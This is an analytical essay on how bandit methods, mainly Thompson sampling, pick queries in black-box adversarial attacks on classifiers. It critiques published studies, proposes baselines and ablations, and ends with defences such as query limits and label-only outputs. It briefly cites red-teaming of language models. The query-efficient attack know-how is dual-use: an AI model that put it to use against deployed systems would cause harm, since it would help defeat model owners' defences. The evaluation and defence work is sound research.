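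Another approach is to keep all the data until a statistical test detects a change, and then discard the old results. Fiandri and colleagues list several UCB-based methods of this kind. These methods have regret bounds of order √(MT), up to logarithms, for M abrupt changes. Discounted and sliding-window UCB have bounds of the same order, so the bounds don't show which approach is better.

A learner can fairly easily detect a change in the arm it currently favors. If that arm's posterior mean is 0.8, the next 50 pulls should yield about 40 successes, give or take 6, so 25 would be strong evidence of a change. But a neglected arm produces no new results to check, so a learner that keeps its full history needs to test such arms from time to time, even when their draws are never the highest.

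## Framing a query-limited adversarial search as a bandit problem

To search for a model's errors with Thompson sampling, the searcher first has to decide what the arms are, what counts as a reward, what a query costs, when the search stops and whether beliefs carry over from one input to the next. Some combinations of these choices leave the searcher with almost nothing to learn.

### Arms, rewards and stopping rules

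Published searches use very different arms. In *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) test models that recognize three-dimensional objects. Each arm is a range of rotations. To pull an arm, the searcher picks a random rotation within the range and submits the rotated object to the model.

*AMEBA* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Lucchese, 2021) gives the searcher a surrogate model, which imitates the target and which the searcher can study without using queries. One arm is to use a query to improve the surrogate, and the other is to use a query to test an adversarial example that already fools the surrogate on the target.

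*CORRATTACK* (Huang, Huang and Zhang, 2020) divides an image into blocks, and each arm is a change to one block. The reward depends on a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to an error.

| Study | Arm | Reward | End of the search | Carried over to the next input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Range of rotations | 1 for an error, otherwise 0 | First error, or ten queries on one object | All success and failure counts |
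| Calzavara and colleagues | Type of step | 1 for an error or a better surrogate, otherwise 0 | Total budget of 1,000 queries used up | All counts and the surrogate |
| Huang and colleagues | Block of the image | Fall in the loss | Little expected improvement from any block | Nothing |

An arm has to be broad enough for one result to be informative about the next. If an arm is a single exact alteration of one input, and the model always gives the same answer to the same query, a second pull wastes a query. An arm that covers a range of rotations avoids this because each pull uses a new rotation.

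Arms can also be too narrow. Zhao and colleagues split each of three rotation angles into d intervals, which gives d³ arms. They mostly use d = 4 (64 arms), but use d = 6 (216 arms) for one analysis. Narrower ranges can isolate the rotations that cause the most errors, but they leave fewer queries for each arm. With one query for each of 2,000 objects, 64 arms get about 31 queries each on average, and 216 arms get about 9.

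The reward is simple when the only aim is to find errors. Calzavara and colleagues also need a reward for improving the surrogate, so they record a success if its accuracy in cross-validation (repeated tests on examples held out of training) rises after the query. A slight improvement in the surrogate then earns the same reward as an error. If training steps succeeded 60 percent of the time and attempts on the target 50 percent, Thompson sampling would mostly choose training, although only errors count in the end. They expect this to correct itself because the surrogate eventually stops improving.

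In most of these searches, each pull uses one query. Calzavara and colleagues ensure this by submitting an example only if it fools the surrogate; otherwise, the searcher moves on to another input. One version of CorrAttack uses two queries per pull. When the number of queries per pull differs between arms, success rates alone are misleading. A two-query arm that succeeds 50 percent of the time is worse than a one-query arm that succeeds 40 percent of the time, because two independent pulls of the one-query arm have a 64 percent chance of at least one success.

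The effort and risk of each query depend on the target. *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (Suya, Tian and colleagues, 2017) points out that each query to a spam filter means sending an email and possibly losing an account.

The query budget may apply to each input or to the whole search. Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, set a budget per input and count the search as a failure if it finds no error within that budget. They study budgets below 1,000 queries, where earlier work typically allowed 10,000 or 100,000. With a total budget, as in AMEBA, the aim is to find as many errors as possible, which is close to the usual bandit goal of maximizing total reward. A searcher who stops at the first error has a different goal, and the difference is largest when there is only one input.

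### One input and yes-or-no answers

Suppose the searcher has one input, sees only whether the model made an error, and stops at the first error. The searcher then learns only from failed attempts, because a success ends the search.

With a uniform prior, an arm with n failures has the posterior Beta(1, n + 1). Write θ̂ for its draw and U for the draw of an untried arm, which is uniform between 0 and 1. Since U falls below any given x with probability x,

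$$\Pr[\hat\theta>U]=\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta]=\frac{1}{n+2}.$$

An arm that has failed once therefore beats an untried arm a third of the time, and an arm that has failed eight times beats it a tenth of the time. More generally, an arm with n failures beats one with m failures with probability (m + 1)/(n + m + 2). Thompson sampling favors whichever arm has failed least, so it comes close to trying the arms in turn.

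With more arms, Thompson sampling becomes less likely to repeat an arm that has failed. After the first failure, it chooses the same arm again only if that arm's sample exceeds those of all K − 1 untried arms, which has probability 2/(K(K + 1)). For 64 arms, that is 1 in 2,080. In a search of ten queries, Thompson sampling tries ten different arms about 97 percent of the time, compared with about 48 percent for random choice. Russo and colleagues introduce the Bernoulli bandit with a horizon that is long relative to the number of arms. Here there are far more arms than queries, so most arms are never tried.

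Taking turns is actually the best a searcher can do if the arms are independent and have the same prior. Let m<sub>i</sub>(k) be the posterior mean of arm i after k failures. If the searcher plans to pull arm i up to n<sub>i</sub> times, the probability that every query fails is

$$\prod_i\prod_{k=0}^{n_i-1}\bigl(1-m_i(k)\bigr).$$

This product depends on how many times each arm is pulled but not on the order. Because m<sub>i</sub>(k) falls with each failure, the product is smallest when the searcher always pulls the arm with the highest current posterior mean. This greedy rule therefore has the best chance of success for any query budget, provided the prior is right. When all arms start with the same prior, the rule cycles through them, pulling each arm once per round.

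Thompson sampling does slightly worse than the greedy rule because it sometimes returns to an arm too soon. With two arms, uniform priors and two queries, the greedy rule tries both arms and succeeds with probability 3/4. Thompson sampling repeats the first arm a third of the time, which lowers the success probability to 2/3 in those cases and to about 0.72 overall.

The searcher needs only one success, so the usual objection to the greedy rule, that a lucky success can make it settle on a worse arm, doesn't apply here.

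Thompson sampling can still compare well with random choice, but a fixed rotation through the arms has the same advantage and needs no posterior. Suppose one of ten arms succeeds 90 percent of the time and the others never do. Rotation finds an error within ten queries 90 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for choosing arms at random.

### When there is something to learn

Learning which arms work best is useful when the searcher has many inputs with similar weaknesses. Suppose that on every input, one of ten arms succeeds half the time and the others succeed 5 percent of the time. A searcher who starts afresh on each input and cycles through the arms needs about 9.5 queries on average to find an error, while one who already knows the best arm needs two. Exploration is then worthwhile because a query that is unlikely to succeed on the current input may reveal an arm that saves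 queries on later ones.

Carrying over the counts from one input to the next is easy but ignores differences between inputs. Suppose an arm always works on half the inputs and never on the rest, and it has 50 successes and 50 failures so far. If it fails on a new input, its posterior mean falls only from 0.500 to 0.495, although it has no chance of working on that input. The searcher may then repeat it until the budget runs out. A better model would give the arm a separate success rate for each input and use earlier inputs to set the prior. A failure could then greatly lower the arm's estimated success rate on the current input while only slightly lowering it for the next.

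Stopping at the first success also distorts the counts. Suppose an arm works on half the inputs, and the searcher uses only that arm, with a budget of ten queries per input. It would record one success on each input where the arm works and ten failures on each of the others, so the recorded success rate would approach 1/11, or about 9 percent. Arms that the searcher tries only after others have failed also look worse than they are, because the searcher mostly uses them on hard inputs. Counting only the first query on each input would avoid both distortions but discard much of the data.

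An informative prior can help even with a single input. If past tests give arm A a Beta(5, 5) prior and arm B a Beta(1, 9) prior, the searcher should start with A. After n failures with A, its posterior mean is 5/(10 + n), which doesn't fall to B's 0.1 until n = 40. With a budget of ten queries, the failures never change which arm has the higher mean, so all the benefit comes from the prior.

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses Thompson sampling to allocate a limited number of attempts when testing language models. The method starts from past success rates and updates between inputs. Starting from past rates is a problem if they are out of date, and feedback helped most in that case.

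Graded feedback lets a searcher learn from failures on a single input. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90, and three alterations lower this to 0.89, 0.85 and 0.60. A searcher who sees only the predicted label can't tell these failures apart, but one who sees the scores can tell that the third alteration is the most promising. The Beta version of Thompson sampling can't use the scores directly. The searcher has to turn them into rewards, for example by treating the fall in probability as the reward in a Gaussian model. However, the alteration that lowers the probability most after one query may not be the one that leads to an error soonest.

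### Reasons for choosing Thompson sampling

Zhao and colleagues chose the Beta version of Thompson sampling because it takes little computation and its posterior is easy to update. They also expected some ranges of rotations to cause more errors than others, so an adaptive search would need fewer queries than a random one. Both are good reasons to keep counts for each arm, but the greedy rule can use the same counts and takes even less computation.

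Computing time is rarely the constraint. Calzavara and colleagues report that a 1,000-query search took about ten minutes at most, and they present this as support for Thompson sampling. Another simple rule would take about as long if it trained the surrogate as often, because Thompson sampling needs only two Beta draws per query, while AMEBA retrains the surrogate after every training step.

Another common reason for using Thompson sampling is that it balances exploration and exploitation. *MAB-MALWARE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses it to allocate a limited number of queries in tests of malware classifiers, and reuses what it learns across samples. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural-network version to allocate costly trials in tests of language models, so that it finds many errors without repeatedly finding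 the same kind. Both searches run over many trials, so exploration can improve later choices. UCB also balances exploration and exploitation, so this isn't a reason to choose Thompson sampling over UCB.

Thompson sampling has no exploration rate to tune, but the user still has to choose the arms, the reward and the strength of the prior, and these choices can matter more. For instance, a strong prior based on outdated success rates takes many failures to correct.

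A more specific advantage is that Thompson sampling tolerates delayed results, as the 2011 experiments showed. In *Asymptotic Performance of Thompson Sampling in the Batched Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kalkanlı and Özgür (2021) proved that it keeps its long-run performance when results arrive in batches, as long as the batch sizes grow more slowly than exponentially. This helps a searcher who sends many queries at once.

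However, a searcher who usually gets each answer before choosing the next query gains nothing from it. Batches also waste queries when the searcher needs only one error. If each query has a 10 percent chance of finding an error, the searcher needs ten queries on average when sending them one at a time, and about 23 when sending them in batches of 20.

The regret theorems would apply to Thompson sampling if each query used a new input, drawn at random from a fixed collection, and the target model never changed. An arm's success rate would then be its average over the collection, and the results would be independent, as the theorems require. Most of these searches query the same input repeatedly, so their results aren't independent.

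AMEBA submits each input to the target at most once when it tries for an error, but it breaks the assumptions in another way, because each training step changes the surrogate and therefore the success rates of both arms. Calzavara and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the two types of step help each other. *Bandit Learning with Delayed Impact of Actions* (2020) gives an example in which Thompson sampling has linear regret because it ignores how its actions affect later rewards. AMEBA may avoid this because its reward for improving the surrogate roughly accounts for later benefits. No theorem guarantees that this reward is the right size, so the case for using Thompson sampling in AMEBA has to come from experiments.

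### Other ways to choose queries

Bayesian optimization also keeps a posterior, usually from a Gaussian process, but it doesn't have to choose queries by random draws. It scores each possible query by how useful the result is likely to be, and makes the one with the highest score. Suya and colleagues use the upper confidence bound as this score, with graded feedback from the model, and stop when the label changes.

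In their test on a neural-network spam filter, with a tight limit on how much an email could change, Bayesian optimization needed 16 queries on average and random search needed more than 400. These averages count each failed search as 500 queries, although Bayesian optimization stopped after 50 and random search after 500.

Shukla and colleagues use Bayesian optimization when the model returns only a label. Their objective is 0 if the model misclassifies the altered input and −1 otherwise, so every query returns −1 until an attack succeeds. A Gaussian process can still learn from these results, because a failed alteration lowers the estimates for similar ones and leaves distant ones uncertain. The search therefore tends to move away from failed alterations, whereas a bandit algorithm that treats arms as independent might try an untested arm almost identical to a failed one.

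Bayesian optimization works poorly with very many dimensions, so Shukla and colleagues search only a much smaller family of alterations. They report success rates 2 to 10 times those of earlier label-only methods, with 10 to 20 times fewer queries. Some of that improvement may come from the smaller family, which other search rules could also use.

CorrAttack combines Bayesian optimization with a contextual bandit. It predicts each block's reward from the block's position and a summary of its appearance, because neighboring blocks tend to have similar effects. It then chooses the block with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the reward would exceed the best so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Every change the searcher keeps alters the image and therefore the later rewards, so CorrAttack drops its oldest results, much like a sliding window, and discards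 results from blocks close to the latest change.

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) use "bandit" in a different sense in *Prior Convictions*. Their search estimates a gradient rather than using posterior draws to choose among separate arms. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the image would bring the model closest to an error, and measuring it one pixel value at a time would take 268,204 queries for the image classifier they tested.

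Ilyas and colleagues reduce the number of queries by reusing information within the same search. This works because the gradient changes little from one step to the next and neighboring pixels have similar gradients. With a limit of 10,000 queries per image and a cap on the change to any pixel, their method failed on 4.6 percent of images and needed an average of 1,117 queries when it succeeded. The best earlier method failed on 22.2 percent and needed an average of 1,735 queries when it succeeded.

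*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The method trains one component to propose alterations and another to predict how well they will work. After each query, it updates the first component 120 times and the second 40 times, which uses a lot of computation to save queries. Training restarts for each image and stops at the first error, so nothing carries over to the next image, but the model's scores provide enough information to learn from within a single search.

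On a standard set of small images, this method and Square Attack, which uses random search, both found an error for every image, with a median of 50 queries for this method and 67 for Square Attack. The gap is much smaller than the one Suya and colleagues found on the spam filter, probably in part because Square Attack is a far better random search than drawing each feature at random.

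## Testing what Thompson sampling adds to an adversarial search

A search that uses Thompson sampling can find many errors for reasons that have little to do with Thompson sampling. The alterations may fool the model whichever one the searcher picks, or the searcher may have more queries or more inputs than the rival method had. To measure what Thompson sampling adds, a researcher can replace it with a simpler rule, keep everything else the same, and see how much worse the search becomes. The two best-documented searches, the rotation search and AMEBA, were published without this test, but their reported figures allow some partial checks.

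### Rotations of three-dimensional objects

Zhao and colleagues tested four models that classify an object from a cloud of points on its surface. The search used 64 ranges of rotations as arms and shared its counts across objects. Each test used 2,000 objects, minus any the model already got wrong. The table covers ModelNet40, a standard collection of objects in 40 categories, and shows the percentage of objects on which the search caused an error. The fourth column is a calculation that assumes the second try succeeds as often as the first.

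| Model | One try | Two tries | Two tries, if independent | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 92.7 | 96.9 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| PointNet++ | 83.7 | 91.3 | 97.4 | 95.7 |
| DG-CNN | 79.6 | 89.8 | 95.8 | 97.3 |
| RS-CNN | 85.7 | 94.2 | 97.9 | 96.8 |

One try was enough to fool the models on 80 to 93 percent of objects, and ten tries were enough on 96 to 98 percent. On a second collection, ShapeNet, the ranges were 74 to 83 percent and 93 to 98 percent. In training, the models had only seen objects turned about the vertical axis, so most other rotations were new to them.

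Zhao and colleagues state that Thompson sampling is "more efficient" than random sampling, but their main results don't include a search that picks rotations uniformly at random. It is unclear whether the one-try column can stand in for one. They describe a single try as a randomly generated rotation, which is true for the first object. But their algorithm initializes the counts only once and carries them over between objects, so by the last object a single try draws on up to 1,999 earlier results.

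The paper's evidence that the arms differ is a heat map of the learned success rates, which are lowest for rotations near zero. The map comes from a separate test that allowed at most 11.25 degrees of rotation about each axis in either direction. In the main test, each arm covered 90 degrees per axis. Rotations as small as those on the map make up only 1/512 of any arm that contains them, so the map gives little information about how much the 64 arms differed.

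Even if the arms differed a good deal, 2,000 queries may have been too few to find the best one. Suppose one arm succeeds 90 percent of the time and the other 63 succeed 80 percent of the time. The Lai–Robbins rate is then about 171 pulls for each worse arm, or 10,800 in total, while a one-try search has about 31 pulls per arm. The 64 arms also exceed the square root of the number of queries, about 45, and Bayati and colleagues found that greedy rules do well in that range. A greedy baseline would therefore have been especially informative.

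There was also little room for improvement. The DG-CNN search used about 1.7 queries per object, assuming the share of unsolved objects falls steadily between the second and the tenth try. Every search needs at least one query, so a perfect rule could have saved only about 0.7 queries per object. A harder test in the same paper left more room for improvement. With up to 100 tries, the search fooled PointNet on 70 percent of objects when rotations were limited to 11.25 degrees per axis, and on 18 percent when they were limited to 5.6 degrees. The arms do differ in this test, but it is easy to guess that the largest permitted rotations work best, so a fixed order that starts with them would be hard for any learning rule to beat.

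### Why a second try succeeds less often

If every try on DG-CNN had an independent 79.6 percent chance of success, two tries would succeed on

$$1-(1-0.796)^2\approx 95.8\%$$

of objects. The observed figure was 89.8 percent. With about 2,000 objects, the standard error is under one point, so chance can't explain the gap. On the other three models, even ten tries did worse than two independent tries would have done.

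The first try left 20.4 percent of objects unsolved, and the second solved half of those. Over the next eight tries, the average success rate per try was about 15 percent. These rates are approximate because the columns may come from separate searches. Differences between arms can't explain this pattern. The learner shares its counts across hundreds of objects, so one failure barely changes them, and it picks its second arm in much the same way as its first. The objects must therefore differ in difficulty, with the first try solving most of the easy ones and leaving the hard ones for later tries.

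This also gives a rough test of whether learning is needed to explain the results. Suppose there are no arms and no learning, and each object has its own fixed chance of being misclassified after a random rotation. If these chances follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, the probability that k tries all fail is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{b+j}{a+b+j}.$$

For DG-CNN, a ≈ 1.35 and b ≈ 0.35 reproduce the one-try and two-try results. The formula then predicts success on 98.5 percent of objects after ten tries, compared with the 97.3 percent that Zhao and colleagues observed. For PointNet, PointNet++ and RS-CNN, it predicts 99.7, 98.2 and 99.6 percent, also above the observed values. The improvement from two tries to ten therefore shows no sign of learning. Learning may still have raised the one-try results, and a different distribution would give somewhat different predictions.

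Shared counts ignore the differences between objects. Wang, Yang and Tao (2022), in *ART-Point*, found that a rotation that fools a model on one object often fools it on others of the same category. Separate counts for each category would use this pattern, but 40 categories and 64 arms make 2,560 pairs, which is more than the number of objects. The categories would have to share some information, for example by using each arm's overall success rate as its prior in every category.

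### Looking for the missing baseline elsewhere

In *Rotation-Invariant Local-to-Global Representation Learning for 3D Point Cloud*, Kim, Park and Han (2020) report results for these models when trained, like those of Zhao and colleagues, with rotations about the vertical axis only. Under arbitrary rotations, DG-CNN's accuracy fell from 92.2 to 20.6 percent and PointNet's from 89.2 to 16.2 percent.

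These accuracies give a lower limit on the success rate of a single random rotation. At most 20.6/92.2, or 22 percent, of the objects that DG-CNN first classified correctly were still classified correctly after a random rotation, so the rotation fooled it on at least 78 percent of them. For PointNet the limit is 82 percent. The one-try search had success rates of 79.6 percent against DG-CNN and 92.7 percent against PointNet. Thompson sampling can therefore account for at most two percentage points of the success rate against DG-CNN and at most eleven against PointNet.

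But these comparisons are weak because the baseline varies so much between papers. In *Global Context Aware Convolutions for 3D Point Cloud Understanding* (2020), PointNet kept 21.6 percent accuracy under random rotations instead of 16.2 percent, although the type of training and test was the same. RS-CNN kept 48.7 percent, which means a random rotation's success rate could be as low as 46 percent, compared with 85.7 percent for the search. This 40-point gap is more likely to come from differences in how the two groups trained and tested the model than from the choice among 64 arms. Only a uniform search on the same trained models could show how much Thompson sampling adds.

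The most direct comparison is in *ART-Point*. Wang and colleagues measured PointNet's average loss, which rises as the model's predictions get worse. The loss was 5.13 for random rotations and 7.35 for rotations found by the Thompson sampling search. But they don't give the number of queries behind each figure, and the search, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, returns the most damaging rotation it has tried. Picking the worst of several random rotations would also raise the loss, without any learning.

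That procedure was already a known baseline, which Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) call worst-of-k in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. It draws k alterations uniformly at random and keeps the one on which the model does worst. They used it to test image classifiers with small rotations and shifts, and found that a few random queries were usually enough to cause an error. The matching baselines for Zhao and colleagues' search would be worst-of-1, worst-of-2 and worst-of-10.

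### Two arms and a thousand queries

AMEBA, from Calzavara and colleagues, has only two arms, improving the surrogate and trying to cause an error, so each arm gets far more data. The first 100 of its 1,000 queries trained the initial surrogate. The researchers compared AMEBA with the usual two-step approach, in which the searcher trains the surrogate first and then makes all the attempts. Nobody had worked out when to switch from training to attempts, so they tried 15 fixed splits, with training sets from 100 to 800 examples in steps of 50.

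The table shows the number of errors found when the target was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The datasets are Spambase (spam filtering), Wine Quality and CodRNA (a biological dataset). A larger change limit lets the searcher alter each input more.

| Dataset | Change limit | AMEBA | Best fixed split | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | Smaller | 395 | 245 | 61% |
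| Spambase | Larger | 560 | 462 | 21% |
| Wine Quality | Smaller | 241 | 230 | 5% |
| Wine Quality | Larger | 454 | 406 | 12% |
| CodRNA | Smaller | 411 | 290 | 42% |
| CodRNA | Larger | 560 | 475 | 18% |

With 2,000 queries, the gain on Spambase with the smaller limit was 40 percent. In a test on handwritten digits with neural networks and 3,000 queries, the gains were 22 to 40 percent. The comparison is demanding in one respect, because a real searcher wouldn't know in advance which of the 15 splits was best.

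AMEBA works well as a whole, but it differs from the fixed splits in several ways besides using Thompson sampling, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of Thompson sampling.

AMEBA found the extra errors by making more attempts, at about the same success rate. On CodRNA with the smaller limit, 64 percent of AMEBA's attempts succeeded, compared with 65 percent for the best split. Dividing the errors by these rates gives about 640 attempts for AMEBA, over 40 percent more than the split's roughly 450. On Spambase with logistic regression as the target, AMEBA found 326 errors in about 490 attempts, and the best split found 186 in about 270.

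One reason for the difference is that a fixed split can leave queries unused. Both methods submit an example to the target only if it already fools the surrogate. In a fixed split, the surrogate stops changing once the attempts begin, so an input that fails to produce such an example is lost and its query goes unused. AMEBA always uses all 1,000 queries, whereas the best split in the logistic regression test left a good part of its budget unused unless it had used about 700 queries for training.

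AMEBA also had more inputs to attack. It took its training inputs from a separate pool, which left all 900 others available to attack. Each fixed split took its additional training inputs from those 900, so a split that trained on 400 more had only 500 left.

Finally, AMEBA puts an input that fails to fool the surrogate back in a queue and tries it again later, when the surrogate may have improved. Calzavara and colleagues tested how much this matters by discarding such inputs instead. On Spambase, when the target was a random forest or AdaBoost, another combination of decision trees, AMEBA found more errors than the best fixed split if it retried these inputs, but fewer if it discarded them.

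Calzavara and colleagues take this as support for adaptive searches, since reusing an input only helps if the surrogate changes between attempts. This supports mixing the two types of step, but a searcher can do that without Thompson sampling, for instance by alternating or tossing a coin. An even simpler rule would attempt an error whenever some input fools the surrogate and train only when none does. AMEBA already follows half of this rule, because it trains whenever it chooses to attempt an error but finds no suitable input. The missing experiment would keep the queue, inputs and budget the same and change only how the searcher picks the next step.

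### What counts as progress for the surrogate

Each training step in AMEBA changes the success rates of both arms, although Thompson sampling treats them as fixed. The queue also changes them, because inputs that easily fool the surrogate leave early. Later attempts therefore use a better surrogate on harder inputs, and these two effects push the success rate in opposite directions. The Beta counts give the first result as much weight as the latest.

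Calzavara and colleagues reply that the two types of step help each other, and that training becomes less rewarding once the surrogate stops improving. Their record of AMEBA's choices on Spambase fits this account. With the smaller change limit and decision trees as the target, AMEBA mostly trained the surrogate at first, then mostly tried to cause errors. Training became common again at the end, when none of the remaining inputs fooled the surrogate. Against logistic regression, AMEBA began by trying to cause errors, switched to training when those attempts went badly, and later returned to attempts. The switches are sensible, but the record doesn't show that they came at the best time. An obvious variant to test would discount old results or use a sliding window.

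The reward for training is a bigger concern. A training step counts as a success if it raises the surrogate's cross-validation accuracy. Suppose the surrogate gets 90 of 100 examples right and a new example changes none of its other predictions. If it gets the new one right too, its accuracy rises slightly, from 90/100 to 91/101. So if the surrogate had stopped learning at 90 percent accuracy, 90 percent of its training steps would still count as successes.

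In practice, retraining also changes some of the other predictions, which can lower the score. On Spambase, AMEBA did move on from training to attempts, so its training arm can't have kept such a high success rate. Still, the reward doesn't measure the value of the step, and Calzavara and colleagues list alternative rewards as future work.

The reward also ignores how many queries remain. Let q be the current chance that an attempt succeeds, δ the amount by which one training step raises that chance, and n the number of attempts still to come. Training costs one attempt now and improves all the later ones, so it pays only if

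$$n\delta>q.$$

With q = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, training is worthwhile while more than 500 attempts remain and wasteful after that. Training on the last query is useless, but AMEBA would still record a success if the accuracy rose. A rule that trains until a fixed point and then only attempts errors avoids this problem if the point is well chosen.

### Baselines that isolate the effect

A test of Thompson sampling should compare it with rules that each lack one of its features, using the same arms, inputs, stopping rule and target model for all of them.

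| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Fixed order against uniform random choice | The benefit of avoiding repeats |
| Greedy against fixed order | The benefit of learning from results |
| Thompson sampling against greedy | The benefit of deliberate exploration |
| Thompson sampling against UCB | The benefit of exploring at random |

Uniform choice is the minimum baseline, usually run as worst-of-k when the searcher has k tries per input. The fixed order can be a simple rotation through the arms. If past results exist, it should start with the arms that did best in them. Otherwise, if the learner starts with an informative prior, the benefit of that prior will be mistaken for a benefit of learning during the search. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* made a similar comparison between past success rates and online feedback.

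The greedy baseline can be too weak when success is common. With a uniform prior and a first arm that succeeds 80 percent of the time, the greedy rule may never try another, which amounts to picking one arm at random and keeping it. Pulling each arm once at the start, or using a more optimistic prior such as Beta(9, 1), makes the baseline competitive.

UCB can also be an unfairly weak baseline. With 2,000 queries and 64 arms, the UCB1 bonus would still be 0.70 after 31 pulls of every arm, so UCB1 would mostly cycle through the arms. KL-UCB with c = 0 is a better choice. If the tester tunes it, they should tune Thompson sampling's prior by the same amount.

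It also helps to know the best possible result, which the tester can find by trying every alteration on every input if there are few enough. Engstrom and colleagues did this for images with a grid of 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 combinations of shifts and rotations. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, trying the whole grid cut a model's accuracy from 93 to 3 percent. If no combination in the grid fools the model on an input, no rule that chooses from the grid can succeed on it, so that input should not count against the rule. Another useful limit is the success rate of the best single arm, chosen after the fact. If that rate is only two percentage points higher than the rate for uniform choice, a rule that learns one ranking of the arms for all inputs has very little to gain.

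### Equal queries and ablations

Every query to the target should count toward the budget, including those used to train a surrogate. If a method finishes early, the report should state how many queries it used, and the comparison should let it use the rest in some reasonable way. Wall-clock time is not a substitute for the query count, because a slow method may still use few queries.

Results at a single budget can also mislead. After ten tries, success rates for all four models in the rotation study were 96 percent or above, so the search rules would have been hard to tell apart. Reporting the success rate after each try shows differences that disappear later. The average number of queries is also useful if failed searches count as having used the full budget. Averaging over only successful searches makes a rule look better if it abandons hard inputs.

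*SoK* (2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, warns about comparisons between methods with different access to the target. Some papers test a new method against an older one designed for a searcher with less information, which can make the older method look weaker than it would with the same information.

In *ART-Point*, for example, Wang and colleagues report that their method, which uses the model's internals, succeeded on 98.5 percent of objects against DG-CNN. They list the Thompson sampling search at 89.8 percent, the same figure Zhao and colleagues reported for two tries. With ten tries the search had reached 97.3 percent, so the gap depends heavily on the number of tries, falling from 8.7 points with two to 1.2 with ten.

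An ablation removes one part of a method and leaves the rest alone. Several would be informative for a search that shares counts across inputs:

- Reset the counts for every new input. If the results stay the same, the search was not learning anything useful from earlier inputs.
- Update the counts with coin tosses that have the same overall success rate as the real results. The search then explores in a similar way but can't learn which arms work.
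- Stop updating halfway through the inputs. The second half then shows how good the learned counts are, without further learning.
- Change how finely the arms divide the alterations. A gain that appears with 64 arms and vanishes with 27 or 125 is probably luck.

For AMEBA, one would also run every selection rule with and without the queue. Calzavara and colleagues showed that the queue matters by removing it while keeping Thompson sampling. To find out whether Thompson sampling matters too, one would remove it and keep the queue.

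### Input orders and error bars

When counts carry over, the order of the inputs affects the result. An arm that happens to be tried on several hard inputs early may get few further pulls, though another order might have favored it. Every rule should therefore be run on the same set of random orders. Thompson sampling also needs several random seeds, because two runs on the same order can differ.

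The choice of inputs adds its own uncertainty. If a search succeeds on a proportion p of n inputs, the standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 100 inputs and a success rate near 77 percent, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. For the difference between two rules tested on separate sets of 100 inputs, it is about 6 points, so a 3-point lead would be very little evidence that one rule is better. For 3 points to equal two standard errors, each rule would need about 1,600 inputs.

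Testing both rules on the same inputs is more efficient, because inputs on which they agree don't affect the difference. Suppose that out of 100 inputs, only Thompson sampling succeeds on 12 and only the baseline succeeds on 6. The difference is 6 points and its standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{12+6-(12-6)^2/100}}{100}\approx 4.2\text{ points},$$

compared with about 6 for separate inputs. If the rules disagree on 18 percent of inputs, about 800 shared inputs are enough to detect a 3-point difference, half as many as before.

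These formulas treat the inputs as independent, which isn't quite true if the counts carry over. The tester can avoid this problem by comparing whole runs, calculating the difference between the two rules for each order and then measuring how much it varies. With only five orders, the estimated standard deviation is itself uncertain by about a third. More orders of the same 100 inputs reduce this uncertainty, but they can't make up for the small number of inputs, because they provide no information about the ones the tester left out.

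Calzavara and colleagues averaged AMEBA's results over ten runs but gave no error bars for the counts. The gain from 245 to 395 errors on Spambase is far too large to be chance, but the gain from 230 to 241 on Wine Quality is less certain. About 70 percent of attempts succeeded there, so 230 errors means roughly 330 attempts, and the number of errors in a single run would have a standard deviation of about 8. If the best split's figure came from one run, AMEBA's lead of 11 is only a little more than one standard deviation. However, picking the best of 15 splits favors a lucky one, so AMEBA's true lead may be larger than 11.

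Someone who owns the target model can avoid most of these difficulties by collecting the results first and comparing the rules afterward. For the rotation search, they could test each of the 2,000 objects with, say, ten random rotations from each of the 64 ranges, which would take 1.28 million queries. Every rule could then run on the stored results, in thousands of different orders, without another query. This works because the target stays the same whatever the searcher does. It wouldn't work for AMEBA, where each choice changes the surrogate and therefore the examples the searcher submits next.

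## What a defender can do about adaptive queries

A model's owner can't see a searcher's posterior but controls much of the data that goes into it. Query limits and prices reduce the number of results the searcher gets, and coarser outputs make each result less informative. False or misleading answers corrupt the searcher's counts, and updating the model makes old counts out of date.

### Limits and prices

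Suppose again that one of ten alterations works half the time on every input and the others work 5 percent of the time. With a limit of five queries per input, a searcher who tries the alterations in random order finds an error on 41 percent of inputs, while one who already knows the best alteration finds an error on 97 percent. A limit per input therefore does little once the searcher has learned from earlier inputs which alteration works best. A limit on the total queries from each account slows that learning, but it also restricts honest customers who need many answers.

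Charging for each query gives the searcher a reason to stop. Suppose a searcher with one input values an error at v, pays c per query and starts with a uniform prior on each arm's success probability. After n failures, an arm's posterior mean is 1/(n + 2), so the next query is worth its price only if v/(n + 2) > c, and the searcher gives up on the arm after about v/c − 2 failures. If an error is worth the price of 20 queries, the searcher gives up after 18 failures per arm, and doubling the price reduces this to 8.

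Neither measure helps much if most alterations work, as in the rotation study, where one query was usually enough.

### Labels instead of scores

A model that returns only the winning label gives the searcher no graded feedback, so searches that rely on small improvements need far more queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports that two label-only searches took roughly 20,000 to 35,000 queries to produce an adversarial example. Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, can succeed in little more than a hundred queries. The settings differ, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain all of it.

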